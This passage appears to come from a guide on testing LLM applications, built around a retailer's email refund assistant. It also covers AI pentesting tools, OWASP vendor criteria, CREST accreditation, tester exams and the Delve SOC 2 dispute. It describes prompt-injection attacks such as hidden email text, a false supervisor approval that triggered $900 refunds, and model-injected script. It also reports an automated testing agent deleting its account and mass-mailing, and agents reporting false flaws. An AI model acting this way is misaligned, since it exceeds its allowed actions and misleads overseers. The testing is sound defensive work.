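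The plan also names the attackers. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM researchers ran on commercial agent products in 2025. For an assistant that fixes software bugs, the testers distinguished outsiders who could only post a bug report from owners who could change the code. For a product that let users build their own agents, they left out users who build a harmful agent on purpose, since that would not reveal a flaw in the platform. For the refund assistant, the attackers are a stranger with an email address and a customer with a real order. An employee who abuses their authority to approve refunds is out of scope.

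Finally, they choose where to test. Eykholt and colleagues attacked the bug-fixing assistant in an isolated copy to avoid disrupting the live service. This precaution is sensible. In April 2026, an automated testing product switched off a web application's login method, deleted its own test account and caused the application to send over 4,800 emails. The retailer's copy has fake customers, a payment system that moves no money and a mail server that delivers only to the testers. OWASP asks testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live system, because results from a different configuration may not apply.

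### Mapping the application and reading its code

The testers draw a map of where text enters the application, who can influence it and what the model can do.

| Part of the application | Who can influence it | What the testers need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's address | Anyone able to forge an email | Does the application check where the message came from? |
| Email text and attachments | Any stranger | Can hidden text trigger an action? |
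| Gift message stored with an order | Whoever placed the order | Does the model read it when someone else asks about the order? |
| Order lookup | The model, by calling a tool | Whose orders will it return? |
| Refund tool | The model, by calling a tool | What stops a payment over the limit, or a second payment? |
| Summary on the dashboard | The model, and so anyone who emails it | Does the browser treat it as text or as code? |

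The sender's address is easy to overlook because an email assistant has no login page. If the application trusted whatever address appeared on a message, an attacker could pose as any customer without prompt injection. The testers send forged messages and check that the application rejects them.

Next the testers read the code. Eykholt and colleagues had the source code and an infrastructure diagram, which they say were not strictly necessary but made the work faster. The refund testers soon notice that the order lookup runs under an account that can read every order, and that the refund function never checks the amount. MDSec's *Large Language Models* warns that developers may make such an interface less secure because they assume only internal software will use it, although prompts can reach it indirectly.

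The testers also examine settings such as the model version, access keys and what stays on the server after each conversation. Eykholt and colleagues found that stored data on the agent-building platform outlasted the session that created it, so one user might reach another's files. The testers therefore check whether one customer's attachments are still stored when the refund assistant handles the next customer's email.

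The surrounding website also needs an ordinary security test. TrustedSec's *Getting Started Using LLMs in Application Testing With an MVP* describes the work as a search for familiar web flaws, such as injection, forged requests and missing access checks, with the model as one step in the attack. Here the testers check whether a warehouse worker's account can open the refund page, and whether a malicious website can make a logged-in employee's browser approve a refund.

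### Attacking the inputs and the tools

Before attacking anything, the testers confirm that a genuine $150 refund goes through and that a $250 request goes to an employee. OWASP recommends this because otherwise testers can't tell whether an attack defeated a control or the control never worked.

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* has separate tests for direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data. For the refund assistant, a hostile customer's email is the direct route and a gift message is an indirect one. The testers send real emails and place real orders with gift messages, because pasting the text into the model's prompt would skip the filters and the code that prepares each message.

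OWASP also advises testing single messages and long exchanges separately, because a model that refuses a single message may comply after several. In one thread, the testers mention a supervisor's approval in passing, then rely on it six emails later. They check the payment records to see whether an attack worked, because the model's reply might confirm a $900 refund that was never made, or include an apology for being unable to help after the refund has gone through.

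Employees approve the larger refunds, so the testers also examine what those employees see. Eykholt and colleagues hid instructions to the bug-fixing assistant in the formatting of a bug report. The model received the instructions, but the person who approved the work could not see them. White text in an email could hide instructions from the employees who approve refunds. The bug-fixing assistant also gave detailed replies when an attack failed, so attackers could practise on their own projects before choosing a more valuable target. Similarly, a customer could practise on the refund assistant with a $20 order.

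The testers then call the tools directly, without the model. They request refunds of $200, $200.01 and a negative amount, a second refund on the same order, and two refunds at the same moment. They also need to check what each permitted tool can do. The bug-fixing assistant could run only commands on an approved list, but some of those commands could start other programs.

### Finding 1: a customer can read other customers' orders

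A finding should let a developer reproduce and fix the flaw, and let a manager see the damage it could do. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises testers to reproduce each flaw from a clean state, keep the requests and responses, record details of the environment, and merge findings that have the same cause.

The testers demonstrate this finding with two test customers, Ana and Ben. Ben emails the assistant Ana's order number and asks when the order will arrive. In 52 of 60 fresh trials, the reply includes Ana's name and home address. As evidence, the testers attach one email, the reply and the log of the tool call, which shows that the lookup returned Ana's full record. When they call the lookup directly on Ben's behalf, it returns her record every time.

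Order numbers run in sequence, so an attacker could collect thousands of names and addresses. Sequential numbers alone would not prove a flaw, because a well-built lookup would block Ben from opening another customer's order even if he guessed its number. One common mistake of AI testing tools, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, is to report guessable numbers as a flaw without checking what another user can open.

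This happens because the lookup was built for warehouse staff and returns any order to any caller. The fix is to have the application pass the verified sender's identity to the lookup, which should then return only that person's orders. Include Security recommends sending the user's credentials in a part of the request that the model can't read or change. A customer who writes by email has no login session, so the retailer's code has to create a short-lived credential for each verified sender.

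### Finding 2: only the prompt limits refunds to $200

The system prompt tells the model never to refund more than $200. When the testers call the refund tool directly and ask for $900 on a test order, the payment system records a $900 refund. They also send an email that falsely says a supervisor has approved an exception, and the model issues the $900 refund in 4 of 60 trials.

Refunds go back to the original card, so a thief can't take money from a stranger's purchase. But a customer could buy a $900 jacket, keep it and get a refund, then do it again from another account. The retailer could lose up to the price of its most expensive product on each order.

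The cause is a missing check in the refund function. Include Security gives a similar example of a chatbot whose prompt lets users reset only their own security token. The chatbot refuses when a user asks to reset Bob's token, then agrees when the same user says that Bob has requested it. The retailer needs a check in code, such as this:

```
def issue_refund(order, amount, customer):
    if order.customer != customer or amount <= 0:
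        return refuse()
    if order.refunded + amount > min(200, order.paid):
        return send_to_staff(order, amount)
    return pay(order, amount)
```

### Finding 3: the dashboard runs code written by the model

The testers send an email asking the assistant to quote a short piece of web code, which only changes the page's title, in its summary. In 11 of 60 trials the summary includes the code, and the employee's browser runs it when the dashboard opens. To test the dashboard separately from the model, the testers also put the code directly into the summary field, and the browser runs it every time.

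Security testers call this flaw cross-site scripting. An attacker's code would run with the employee's access, so it could read customer records or approve a refund of any size. Such an approval would bypass the repair to finding 2, because the code would use the employee's own approval button.

The dashboard inserts the summary into the page as web code. The developers can fix this by encoding the summary so that the browser displays it as text instead of running it. If employees want bold text or lists, the developers can allow those formats and remove all other code. The page should also block images from outside addresses to prevent a leak like EchoLeak.

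### What repeated trials show

The false approval in finding 2 worked in 4 of 60 trials (6.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 16%). The exact rate hardly affects what the retailer should do, because one success shows that the limit can fail. Rates are harder to interpret when every attempt fails.

Suppose the retailer only rewords the prompt, and the same email then fails 60 times in a row. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)^60. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For n trials without a success, it is:

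1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That gives about 4.9% for 60 trials and 1.0% for 300. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. At a 4.9% success rate, an attacker would need to send about 20 emails on average for each success, which is little work for a free $900 jacket.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and have the same chance of success, so the testers start each one with a new conversation and a reset order. Even then, sending one email 300 times measures the success rate of that email only. Sending 300 different emails tests more attacks, but an attacker may still write one that the testers did not think of, as the adaptive search did against GPT-5 Mini.

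If the testers try 40 versions of an email and report the one that did best, its score will probably be too high because of luck, so they should run new trials on that version. All of these figures go out of date if the model or prompt later changes.

The code in finding 2 doesn't need 3,000 trials, because a reviewer can read it and see that no wording in an email changes the comparison with $200. The reviewer still has to check that every route to a payment goes through this function, and that the value of "customer" comes from the verified sender, not the model. Two requests that arrive together could also both read the amount already refunded as zero before either updates it, so two refunds of $150 would pass. The developers can prevent this by making the second request wait for the first to finish.

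### What "98% safe" leaves unknown

Suppose the retailer had instead bought a scan that sends 500 stock jailbreak prompts to the model. Ten of them work, and the vendor reports that the assistant is "98% safe".

The 98% score describes how one model answered 500 old prompts. The scan sent no emails, looked up no orders, requested no refunds and never opened the dashboard, so all three flaws could be present even if the score were 100%. The score also counts every successful attack equally. The ten in this scan might all have produced mild insults, or some might have produced instructions for a weapon, and a $900 refund would have counted as one failure in 500.

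The retailer can't tell whether the vendor tested the bare model or the model with the retailer's own prompt and filters, or who decided which replies were harmful. If the scan tried each prompt only once, some of the 490 prompts that failed might succeed on a second attempt. An accurate report would state that ten of 500 stock prompts produced a harmful reply, show those replies, and state that nobody tested the tools, the permissions or the display. OWASP treats such gaps in coverage as findings.

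### Fixing and retesting

Many companies leave flaws unfixed even after a good report describes them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* covers a 2026 report from the testing company Cobalt, which found that companies had fixed only 38% of the flaws in LLM applications, the lowest rate for any type of system. The average time to fix one had risen from 19 days to 36.

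Those 36 days can affect whether a company qualifies for a retest. In spring 2026 the AI testing company XBOW offered one free retest within 30 days of the end of a test, while its competitor Aikido allowed unlimited retests for 90 days. A retailer with average repair times could miss XBOW's limit.

For each repair, the testers repeat the original attack, try variations and check that genuine customers can still get help. Ben's request should fail, and Ana should still be able to ask about her own order. A direct request for $200.01 should go to an employee, as should the second of two $150 refunds on one order. If the retailer has only reworded the prompt, the direct request for $900 will still succeed, so finding 2 will remain open even if every hostile email now fails.

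### What AI-run testing tools find and miss

AI agents can now carry out much of a web application test without a person directing each step. In *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, Carettoni and Trummer report on a trial that their consultancy, Doyensec, ran in March and April 2026. Products from Aikido and XBOW each tested two randomly chosen open-source applications, at about $4,000 per test. Doyensec's staff then checked every finding by hand.

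| | Aikido | XBOW |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws reported | 49 | 31 |
| False findings | 2 | 1 |
| Correct severity | 69% | 68% |

These rates of false findings are very low. But only seven findings clearly matched between the two products, so by that count Aikido's missed 24 flaws that XBOW's found, and XBOW's missed 42 that Aikido's found. The true overlap is probably larger, because Carettoni and Trummer suspected that some findings with different descriptions had the same cause. They did not look for flaws that both products missed. Aikido paid for the study and had some say in its constraints, but not in how the results were collected or presented.

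XBOW's product, which caused the disruption mentioned earlier, accepted only one user account per test. That makes it harder to find flaws like the one between Ana and Ben, although the product did report such a flaw in one application.

Hacktron, another vendor, ran its own tool on one of the two applications for $350. By Hacktron's own count, 27 of 31 findings were real, and the tool caught eight of ten flaws that the application's developers had recently fixed. One of the two it missed was an access-control flaw. Only 22% of the tool's severity ratings were right, so a company that fixed the "critical" findings first would have wasted some effort.

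Findings 1 and 2 are business-logic flaws, in which a request looks ordinary but breaks a rule specific to the company. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 132 real flaws of this type, with product names and other clues removed so that an agent could not simply recall a published flaw. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, found the target flaw in 23.11% of attempts.

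Across six agents, access to the source code raised the success rate from 11.11% to 18.06%, which is a good reason to give testers the code. In a separate comparison on 20 of the flaws, restoring the product names raised the success rate from 21.25% to 40.83%. A retailer's private application is more like the anonymous version, since no model has been trained on descriptions of its flaws.

Agents failed most often because they did not work out who should be denied what. Extra time and budget seldom solved this. When agents had three times as long and ten times the budget on ten of the hardest flaws, only 8 of 160 planned attempts succeeded. Stronger models may do better, but the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra blocked every attempt in this part of the study. Agents also got no credit for finding a real flaw other than the target.

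Agents also make the opposite mistake and report flaws that don't exist. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026), agents reported more than 200 flaws in about 25 web applications. Each report included a working demonstration, but many were still false. One agent reported that user A could reach user B's data, but the application's rules allowed both users to see the same data. An agent testing the retailer could make the same mistake with a couple who share an account. The retailer can reduce both kinds of error by giving the tool two test accounts and a written list of who may see and do what.

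Automatic checks can confirm some findings. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt (2025) describes a check for an agent that claims to control a database. The agent is asked for two requests, one that should make the database pause for one second and another that should make it pause for five. Ordinary code then sends both and measures the difference in delay. For the refund assistant, code could check whether the payment records contain a refund above $200. A stricter check rejects more false findings but may also reject real ones.

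Letting another model judge the findings is riskier. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), an agent that reviewed scanner warnings wrongly dismissed 22% of the real flaws. It rarely made this mistake with classic injection flaws, so its error rate on some other types was much higher than 22%. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a review of 111 studies. The reviewers warn against letting one model both carry out an action and decide whether it worked. They also found that agents often lose track of identities, sessions and permissions as an attack moves from one stage to the next. A test of Ana's and Ben's access depends on tracking all three correctly.

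Human testers also miss a lot. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals and several AI agents attack a university network of about 8,000 machines. Most of the professionals found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. The best agent came second overall, and nine of its eleven findings were valid. Some versions of it cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The agents used models from 2025, so agents with newer models may well do better.

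Practitioners disagree widely about how well automated tools perform. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Beginning of the End of Human Penetration Testing* compares several AI tools with human testers and reports that the tools were much faster and at least as accurate, but gives no counts. In Cobalt's survey, 78% of respondents said that fully automated tools had missed critical flaws, though Cobalt sells tests that people carry out.

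The retailer could sensibly use both an AI tool and a human tester. The tool can attack the copy after every change to the code, and would have a good chance of finding the dashboard flaw, because it is easy to check whether a browser runs the test code. A person should confirm what the tool reports and spend the remaining time on the retailer's own rules, including ones nobody has written down yet, such as whether the $200 limit applies to each refund or each order.

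## Choosing a testing firm: the OWASP criteria and professional credentials

Before a test starts, a buyer can judge a testing firm by little more than its proposal and credentials. *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, a guide that OWASP (2026) published in February, helps buyers assess the proposal. Most of the credentials are new. In August 2026, CREST, a non-profit body that accredits security companies, opened an accreditation for firms that test AI systems, and training companies now sell exams to individual testers.

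### What OWASP asks of a testing firm

The guide, by OWASP's GenAI Security Project, covers both consultancies and automated tools. According to OWASP's summary, it is meant to help buyers distinguish meaningful attacks from superficial testing that only tries jailbreaks.

Security vendors play a large part in that project. In March, OWASP (2026) announced eight new sponsors, including Fujitsu, which was developing its own LLM vulnerability scanner and had contributed to OWASP's guidelines. Another of the eight, Straiker, sells automated attack testing for AI agents, and its chief architect, Venkata Sai Kishore Modalavalasa, actively contributes to the project.

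Some of the criteria favour companies that sell software, though nothing above shows that a sponsor wrote them to suit its own product. One such criterion is that a vendor's tests should plug into the customer's development process, so that they run again after each code change. An automated product can do this easily, unlike two consultants hired for a fortnight. A buyer who scores every proposal against the full list could mark down a good consultancy for lacking a feature the job doesn't need.

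Vendors also use OWASP's name in their marketing. OWASP says that its *AI Security Landscape*, a directory with 39 entries under red teaming, is not an endorsement. But in *Three Landscapes, One Security Shift* (Modalavalasa, 2026), Straiker's architect treats the company's place in three OWASP landscapes as a sign of how well it designed its product. A listing shows a buyer that a product exists and roughly what it is for.

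The guide divides AI applications into simple and advanced systems. Help Net Security explains that simple systems include customer chatbots, assistants that answer staff questions, and RAG applications that search internal documents. Advanced systems take actions, and include agents that call tools, groups of agents that message each other, and applications that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. The clothing retailer's refund assistant is advanced because it can pay out money.

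For a simple system, a firm should be able to spread an attack over several messages, pose as different people, and interfere with what the document search returns. For an advanced system, it should also test whether a user can get an ordinary agent to call a tool reserved for administrators, whether one agent can pass hostile text to another, and whether text planted in an agent's memory affects a later session. OWASP treats tests across sessions as a minimum for advanced systems because many of them store information between sessions.

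According to the guide, a good firm writes attacks for the buyer's application and finds flaws that nobody knew about. Its report explains how each flaw could harm the business, and a person has checked every serious finding in it. Warning signs include stock jailbreaks presented as original work, promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, and tests that cover only the model's text and not what its tools did.

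OWASP also wants firms to report measurements that a buyer can understand. For simple systems, these include how often jailbreaks work, how often attacks get past a guardrail, how serious any leaks are, and how often the model invents answers. Schulhoff does not count invented answers as a security problem. They can still cost a company money, but a vendor that found nothing else could fill a security report with them.

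For advanced systems, the measurements include how often the model uses a tool incorrectly and how often it makes an unsafe tool call. The refund assistant had an unsafe-call rate of 6.7% when tested with the false-approval email. A clumsier email might have produced a rate of 0% and a better one perhaps 50%, so a buyer needs to see the attack as well as the percentage. OWASP warns against scores if the vendor can't explain the severity ratings or nobody can reproduce the results.

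Attacks on language models can be hard to reproduce. If the retailer's developer sent the false-approval email ten more times, there would be a 50% chance that all ten attempts failed, and the developer might dismiss a real flaw. The guide therefore calls for logs detailed enough to replay a multi-step attack exactly. The developer can use a replay to see what happened, but still needs fresh trials to measure how often the attack succeeds.

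Those logs may contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. Buyers should expect specific answers about how long the firm keeps prompts and replies, who can read them, how it isolates the sensitive ones, and whether it sends any to an outside model provider. Promptfoo's servers, for example, grade many test results by default. For sensitive work, the guide recommends a product that runs on the buyer's own machines.

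### Two proposals for the refund assistant

Suppose the retailer has not yet hired anyone to test its refund assistant, and receives two proposals, both invented here. The strong one reads:

> Two testers, named below, will spend ten days on an isolated copy of the assistant. They will act as a stranger with an email address and as a customer with a real order. They will hide instructions in emails, attachments and gift messages, and will call the order and refund tools directly from two customer accounts. They will repeat each attack at least 60 times from a fresh start, confirm every serious finding by hand, and give you the logs. Our attack software runs on our own machines, and we delete your data after 30 days. We will not test your warehouse software.

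The weak one reads:

> Our AI-powered platform launches 10,000 proprietary attacks in one click, with complete coverage of the OWASP Top 10. Within 24 hours you will have a security score out of 100 and a badge for your website. We take the privacy of your data very seriously.

The criteria easily distinguish these two firms. The weak firm promises one-click testing and complete coverage, offers an unexplained score, and says nothing specific about data. It never mentions orders, refunds or email, so it has probably not asked what the assistant does. The strong firm describes who its testers will pretend to be and what they will attack, and admits that its testing will leave something out.

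But the weak firm could read the free guide and write a much better proposal in an afternoon without changing how it tests. The retailer therefore needs to ask for things that take real work to produce.

| Criterion | What a weak firm can write | What is harder to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks over several messages | "We support multi-turn attacks" | The full log of one such attack from an earlier job, with the client's details removed |
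| Original attacks | "10,000 proprietary attacks" | A new attack on the retailer's refund rules, written during a trial day |
| Tests of tools | "We cover agents and tools" | A payment record that shows the attack produced a refund |
| Human checks | "Experts review critical findings" | A call with the person who confirmed one of them |
| Reproducible results | "All findings are reproducible" | Written steps that the retailer's own developer can follow successfully |
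| Data handling | "We take privacy seriously" | A contract with a deletion date and a list of every company that will receive the data |

A log from an earlier job could come from the firm's best tester or from an unusually easy client. A trial on a copy of the assistant with planted flaws avoids that problem because every firm faces the same task.

The retailer can also specify the amount of testing in the contract. OWASP's separate guidance on AI security testing recommends agreeing on minimum coverage in advance, including which layers of the system the testers will attack, how deeply, and with how many prompts. For the refund assistant, the contract could require attacks on the refund tool both by email and by direct request. A firm that ran only stock prompts would then be in breach of contract.

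### Objections from a testing company

About two weeks after the guide came out, the German company usd AG assessed it in *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026). The company found the guide useful but raised three objections. These need checking against other evidence, because all three favour the way usd says it works, and the company sells penetration tests of AI applications and invites readers of the article to get in touch.

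usd considers the division into simple and advanced systems too broad, because a chatbot that looks simple may process sensitive data, connect to internal software or trigger actions. EchoLeak supports this objection, because Copilot was doing a typical job for one of OWASP's simple systems.

The guide lists data leaks among the risks of simple systems. The division is more likely to cause trouble when a buyer uses it to set a budget and decides that a "simple" assistant with access to every employee's mailbox needs only a cheap test. The budget is better based on what an attacker could reach through the application.

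usd also thinks the guide gives automated tools too much prominence. In its view, tools do valuable standard checks but can't yet match experienced people at creative attacks that depend on the context, particularly attacks on agents. Yang and colleagues' experiment gives some support for this, since even the best AI agent usually missed the target business-logic flaw. But usd earns money from its experts' time, and the professionals in Lin and colleagues' test missed many flaws too.

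OWASP partly addresses this objection by requiring a person to confirm serious findings. This removes false alarms but does not catch flaws the tool missed.

Finally, usd objects that the guide concentrates on the AI and neglects the websites, apps and other software around it. For example, the strong proposal does well on OWASP's criteria but doesn't mention the staff dashboard, so the testers could easily miss the cross-site scripting flaw there.

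OWASP's separate testing guidance advises combining AI red teaming with conventional application security testing, but a buyer who reads only the vendor criteria could miss this. The retailer should ask the strong firm to test the dashboard too, perhaps adding a day or two for it.

usd points out that German-speaking buyers would call most of the services in the guide penetration tests, despite the words "red teaming" in the title. A buyer can use the same questions whichever name the firm prefers.

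### CREST accreditation for firms

CREST's new accreditation, Security Testing of AI, assesses the testing firm rather than the client's application. According to *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026), the assessment covers the firm's technical expertise, the competence of its testers, its methods and tools, its quality controls, and the evidence for its conclusions.

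The standard requires a view of an AI system that includes the model's instructions, data sources, memory and tools, and other systems that the model's output affects. The retailer's staff dashboard is one of those systems, so an accredited firm should know to test it.

A firm must also hold CREST's ordinary penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. This excludes companies that can write jailbreaks but cannot test a website, and may exclude some good AI specialists who work alongside a separate web-testing firm. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* reports that firms outside CREST's membership can also apply.

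Accreditation shows that CREST found a firm capable of this work, but it doesn't commit the firm to using all its skills on every job. If the retailer buys two days of testing and leaves out the dashboard, an accredited firm may never look at it. Neither Tarre nor Compare the Cloud mentions a practical trial in which a firm has to find planted flaws, so buyers may learn more from the accreditation about a firm's methods than about its results.

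Buyers could also confuse it with another CREST accreditation, which Simpson (2026) announced in July for firms that use AI to carry out penetration tests. The other accreditation covers the governance, transparency and oversight of the firm's own AI, which matters because 69% of penetration testing providers in CREST's research already use AI. But a firm could get it without ever having tested an LLM-integrated application.

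The first ten firms to receive CREST's accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing include Closed Door Security and ImmuniWeb, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. More than 100 companies have also signed CREST's AI Charter, a public commitment to use AI responsibly that involves no assessment of their skill. A salesperson could describe any of these as "CREST recognition for AI", so the retailer should ask for the accreditation's exact name and confirm it with CREST.

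CREST is a non-profit, but many of the firms it assesses are its members, and it developed the AI standards with an industry working group. Those firms will benefit if buyers start requiring accreditation. The chief executive of Closed Door Security praised the new standard in CREST's July announcement, and the company was then among the first accredited under it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* quotes CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, as saying that the July accreditation is part of the body's existing complaints and discipline process. A buyer who receives poor work from one of these firms can therefore complain to CREST as well as to the firm.

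### Exams for individual testers

OffSec, Learn Prompting and EC-Council each sell an exam for people who attack AI systems, and training for it. A respected exam helps them sell courses, but they also have some reason not to make it too hard, since few people will pay for an exam that almost everyone fails.

| Exam | Issuer | Time allowed | What candidates do | Advertised price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
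| OSAI+ | OffSec | 24 hours, then 24 more for the report | Attack a simulated company network and write a report | From $1,749 for the course |
| AIRTP+ | Learn Prompting | 24 hours | Answer 40 questions and attempt two live challenges | $299, or $1,199 with the course |
| COASP | EC-Council | 6 hours | Answer 65 multiple-choice questions and do 5 practical tasks | $100 application fee, plus the exam |

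OffSec's OSAI+ is the most practical of these exams. A proctor supervises candidates remotely while they try to break into a network of ten machines, two of which have no deliberate flaws. Their report must be detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat every attack, and they lose points for missing evidence. This is close to what OWASP asks of testing firms.

The marking scheme also makes AI skills essential. Judging by the point values, five of the eight scored targets focus on AI and carry 15 points each, while the other three are worth 25 points in total. The pass mark is 75, so a candidate must break into at least four of the five AI targets. OffSec's *AI-300*, the course for the exam, covers attacks on RAG systems, groups of agents and the infrastructure that runs them.

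Candidates may use any software, and OffSec strongly encourages them to use AI throughout. A pass therefore shows what someone can do with AI's help, which is reasonable because many testers work that way. A pass is weaker evidence that the person would notice an unwritten business rule.

Learn Prompting, a company that Schulhoff co-founded, offers the *AI Red Teaming Professional Certification (AIRTP+)*. Its listed topics are prompt injection, jailbreaking and defences. Candidates may use their notes. The certificate lasts two years, which is sensible because an attack that worked well on a 2024 model may be of little use now.

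The exam's preparatory course covers some of the software connections that Schulhoff's essay recommends testing, including agents, database queries and code execution. But the three practical projects in Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming and AI Security Masterclass + AIRTP+ Certification* all use HackAPrompt, where players write prompts to make a model break its instructions. A retailer considering someone with this certificate should ask whether they have also tested real tools and access rights.

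COASP contains much less practical work. EC-Council's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional* gives a pass mark of 70–80% on 70 questions. The table's split between practical tasks and other questions comes from Phoenix TS's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional*, a page from a company that sells training for the exam. If every question carries the same weight, a candidate who fails all five practical tasks can still score up to 93%.

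Phoenix TS's broad course outline includes modules on attacks against training data, model privacy and the supply chain, and on incident response. Much of this would help someone at a company that trains its own models, but the retailer rents its model. Exam candidates need either two years' work in information security or EC-Council's official training, according to EC-Council's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)*. Someone can therefore qualify by buying a course, without having tested a system for a client.

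### Whether credentials predict better findings

CREST, OffSec, Learn Prompting and EC-Council describe their credentials in some detail, but none offers evidence that holders find more flaws than other testers. There has been little time to collect such evidence for the newest credentials. OffSec gives 15 July 2026 as the first date for the OSAI+ exam, and CREST opened its accreditation for testing AI systems six weeks later.

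A researcher could study this by giving certified and uncertified testers the same application with planted flaws. If the certified testers found more of the flaws, the credential would help a buyer choose a tester, whether the course had taught them anything or had only attracted people who were already good.

A credential can help even if some careless firms get it. In the market example with invented prices, half the firms did careful work, and those firms could survive only if buyers believed that at least five firms in seven were careful. Suppose 80% of careful firms obtain a credential. At least five in seven holders will then be careful if no more than 32% of careless firms obtain it too. If 60% of careless firms obtain it, only 57% of holders will be careful, and a buyer who knows this still won't pay enough for careful work.

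Those percentages are guesses, because nobody has published the real ones for CREST's accreditation or for these exams. OSAI+ requires candidates to break into machines and document every step, while COASP consists mostly of multiple-choice questions, so OSAI+ is probably harder for a careless tester to pass. That is a reason to give it more weight, but it is based on the design of the exams rather than measured results.

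Firms can also advertise a certified employee and then send someone else. The retailer should have the contract name the people who will do the work. It should also ask each of them to describe a flaw they found on a previous job, how they confirmed it and what the client changed.

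## Delve and the dispute over mass-produced SOC 2 reports

Many companies will not buy software until the supplier shows them a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's security controls. Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps suppliers get these reports quickly. In March 2026 an anonymous customer alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had looked at the evidence (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). Delve denies this and says that independent auditors test the controls and issue the reports.

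### How a SOC 2 examination should work

Suppose the clothing retailer wants another company to host its refund assistant. The host's managers begin by describing their system, including the software, the staff who run it and the controls that protect customers' data. One control might be closing a departing employee's accounts within one working day. The managers also sign a statement that the description is accurate.

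An accountant at an independent, licensed firm then designs a test for each control. For the departing employees, the accountant gets a list of everyone who left, checks it against the payroll for missing names, and picks a sample. The accountant then compares each person's last day with the logged date their account closed. An account that stayed open for nine days after the person left is an exception, which the accountant should list in the report. If the exceptions are serious enough, they also affect the overall opinion.

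Suppose 40 people left and the host closed four of their accounts late. A random sample of 10 has a 70% chance of including at least one of the four, and a sample of 25 has a chance of over 98%. If only five people had left, the accountant could check them all, so the right sample size depends on the company.

The finished report contains the accountant's opinion, the managers' statement, the description of the system, and a list of controls with the test and result for each. The managers provide the description and the controls, often with help from a consultant or a software platform. Only the accountant may write the opinion, the tests and the results.

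A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year. For a Type 1 report, the accountant might read the host's procedure for departing employees and confirm that it is in place. Only a Type 2 report requires the accountant to check whether the host followed that procedure for a sample of employees who left, so it is more useful to the retailer.

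According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, a SOC 2 report can address security, availability, confidentiality, privacy, and whether the system processes data correctly. A report on the host's security may therefore contain nothing about privacy.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for how a company manages information security. The company has to identify its risks, decide what to do about each one, and check that its measures work. An assessor from a certification body reviews the documents, then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter audits each year. The retailer would see the certificate and its scope, but not a list of tests and results. It can ask for the "statement of applicability", in which the host lists the controls it uses and explains why it left others out.

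The host could have both a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate even though its order lookup gives Ana's address to Ben, if its list of controls does not include checking who owns an order.

### What the leaked drafts contained

Delve started in 2023 and joined the start-up programme Y Combinator the following year. It later raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. In December 2025 an unknown sender told hundreds of Delve's customers that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was open to the public. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve's chief executive confirmed the leak a few days later but assured customers that their reports were still valid.

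DeepDelver and people at other customers then analysed 575 leaked files, made up of 81 ISO 27001 forms and 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type 2. A sentence about security software that scans devices appeared in 493 of the SOC 2 reports, and another sentence, with a grammatical mistake, appeared in 492. Corporate Compliance Insights describes 493 of the reports as nearly identical, but that number comes from searching for particular sentences, not from comparing whole reports.

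Shared sentences in the description could mean that customers used the same template. The more serious allegations are about the parts that only an accountant may write. DeepDelver found drafts that already contained the auditor's opinion, tests and results, although the customer had not yet described its business. One row of the spreadsheet contained meaningless letters such as "sdf", and the same letters appeared in the matching draft. This is good evidence that software generated the drafts from the spreadsheet.

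All 259 Type 2 drafts contained the same tests and results. In each one, the auditor supposedly could not test four controls because there had been no security incidents, significant changes to key staff, lost customers or cyberattacks. The fourth control was insurance against cyberattacks, but an accountant can test whether a company has insurance by reading the policy.

The result about lost customers is particularly hard to believe. If each company had only a 2% chance of losing a customer during its period, the chance that none of the 259 did would be about 0.5%. This assumes the companies' losses were independent, but 2% is probably too low for young software companies.

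According to DeepDelver, every Type 2 draft for Delve's usual SOC 2 audit firm also recorded that the auditor had checked daily backups and examined a sample of new contractors. DeepDelver's own company did not make daily backups and had no contractors.

DeepDelver is not a neutral source. The author is anonymous, accuses named people of deliberate misconduct, and admits that the author's own company, a Delve customer, adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and minutes of a board meeting that never took place. That gives the author a reason to blame Delve. But DeepDelver also published the drafts, so other people can repeat the searches. Publication harmed the other customers, because some of the drafts contain signatures and diagrams of their networks.

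### Delve's reply and the legal position

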